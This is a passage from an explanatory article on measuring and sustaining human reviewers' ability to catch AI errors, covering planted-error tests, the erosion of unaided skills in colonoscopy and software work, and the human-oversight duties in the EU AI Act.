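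This calculation is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers do as well when errors are rarer and have as much time for each item as before. At five minutes an item, checking 1,000 items takes about 83 hours and checking 10,000 takes 833. A team that still has only 83 hours can spend 30 seconds on each. If its miss rate rises to 60%, it will let through 60 errors. To let through no more than the original 20, it would need a miss rate of 20%. The manager may do better to use automatic checks first, or to limit the volume to what her reviewers can handle.

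### Step 4: Monitor misses and retest

Managers have to look for missed errors, which otherwise go unnoticed until they cause trouble or someone else finds them. Rechecking some of the approved work reveals little when errors are rare. In the example with 10,000 items, about 0.4% still contain an error after review. A manager who rechecks 200 items has a 45% chance of finding no errors, and that result would be consistent with a true rate as high as 1.5%.

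Planted errors are more informative. If reviewers miss 40 of 100, their true miss rate on errors like these is probably between 30% and 50%. If they miss 8 of 20, the range is about 20% to 60%. The manager should spread the planted errors over weeks so that they stay uncommon, and must remove them before the work goes out. Reviewers may learn what planted errors look like, so she should vary them and add real errors that came to light later.

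Telling reviewers which errors they missed could also train them. Programmers dealt with more silent defects after they saw how their earlier solutions had performed. Watching the agent fail seemed to make them careful only briefly. Planted errors still misled doctors who had taken a course on AI. Regular feedback looks more promising than a single course, but these experiments didn't compare the two.

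It is easier to count how often reviewers overrule the AI. Sánchez proposes studying this rate as a possible warning sign but cautions against using it alone. A rate near zero may mean that reviewers accept everything, that the AI is very accurate or that the workflow leaves no room to disagree. A high rate may mean that reviewers are tired of alerts. The rate would be easier to interpret if reviewers wrote down why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice.

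Some failures are hard for a reviewer to notice because she sees one case at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers later tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found, as Sánchez describes, that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor might have noticed the false alerts on her own ward, but she would have had trouble telling how many cases the program missed. Someone therefore has to compare the AI's output with what happened to patients across the whole hospital.

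Reviewers need a new trial, using the new model's output, whenever the model changes. One of the people who were very good at recognising AI articles did badly when a new model arrived. Catch rates for factual errors may change less, but a manager can't assume so. She should decide in advance the lowest catch rate she will accept and what she will do if the rate falls below it, because she will be tempted to lower the standard once work piles up.

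### Where future reviewers will come from

These steps assume that some people can do the work without AI. Routine AI use could reduce their number by weakening experienced people's skills or by keeping beginners from developing those skills.

The main evidence on experienced people comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find these growths. The study included only colonoscopies that doctors did without AI. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

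Sánchez treats this as an early signal that the doctors' unaided performance may have declined. The study had no comparison group, so a seasonal change, a longer trend or a different mix of patients could explain the drop. For instance, if doctors used the AI mainly for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the detection rate among the remaining patients would fall even if the doctors' skill hadn't changed. The researchers also couldn't count the adenomas that doctors missed. If the doctors did become less watchful, this may be a habit that a few weeks of unaided practice would reverse.

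Patients may still gain overall while the AI is working. In a randomised trial, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas from 40.4% to 54.8%. Losing unaided skill matters most when the AI is unavailable, or when a hospital relies on doctors to find what the AI missed.

The evidence on beginners is more descriptive. In *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) studied ten software engineers with at most a year of full-time experience and ten senior engineers with at least five. On unfamiliar tasks, the juniors often relied too heavily on AI agents, or tried to correct the agents' mistakes without much intuition. The seniors used AI more selectively, for ideas or low-level tasks. They said they had developed their own skills through trial and error, which juniors may do less of if an agent does the work for them.

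This doesn't show that AI stops juniors from learning. Juniors lacked the judgement of seniors long before AI, and the study didn't follow them over time or compare them with juniors who worked without AI. The 2026 experiment with translation trainees is a partial counterexample, because trainees who corrected machine translations improved more than those who translated from scratch, though mostly in fluency. Correcting a machine's work may therefore be least effective for learning to catch the errors that are hardest to see.

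Feng and colleagues recommend that juniors document and justify their main prompts, and that seniors review this reasoning along with the code. Sánchez suggests regular practice without AI and periodic tests of unaided skill, but nobody knows how often either is necessary. Both proposals cost money now, while the benefit comes years later and may go to a competitor that has since hired the junior. Companies acting separately may therefore train too few successors, and Feng and colleagues note that some are already cutting junior jobs.

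### What EU law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act will legally require parts of this procedure for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. The examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include exam scoring and AI in the safety components of products such as surgical robots, but not ordinary translation or code review.

Article 14 covers the design of the system. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a high-risk system must enable the people who oversee it to:

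- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely.

When a system uses faces or other physical traits to identify people at a distance, the law also requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. It allows exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities. A second reviewer adds less protection if both people tend to make the same mistakes.

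Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*) and to give them the support they need. The organisations must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities.

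Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or requires organisations to measure theirs. Awareness of automation bias is also a low standard, since people who know about the bias can still fall for it. The EU has made its separate duty on AI training fairly undemanding too. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

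Regulators may find competence hard to check, because ordinary compliance tests can't easily show whether human oversight is effective, as Langer and colleagues point out. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of competent oversight. A record of how many planted errors each reviewer caught, and on which model's work, would be much better evidence than a chart of who holds which job.

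As of December 2026, neither article applies. The EU postponed both after technical standards fell behind schedule. The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists separately, including exam scoring, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing safety laws cover, which Sánchez says include most medical devices with AI. The Commission may limit some of the Article 14 requirements for these products where other EU laws protect people at least as well, and has until August 2027 to specify which. An exam board that starts testing its reviewers now could have almost a year of results before the duties apply, and a hospital could have more than a year and a half.
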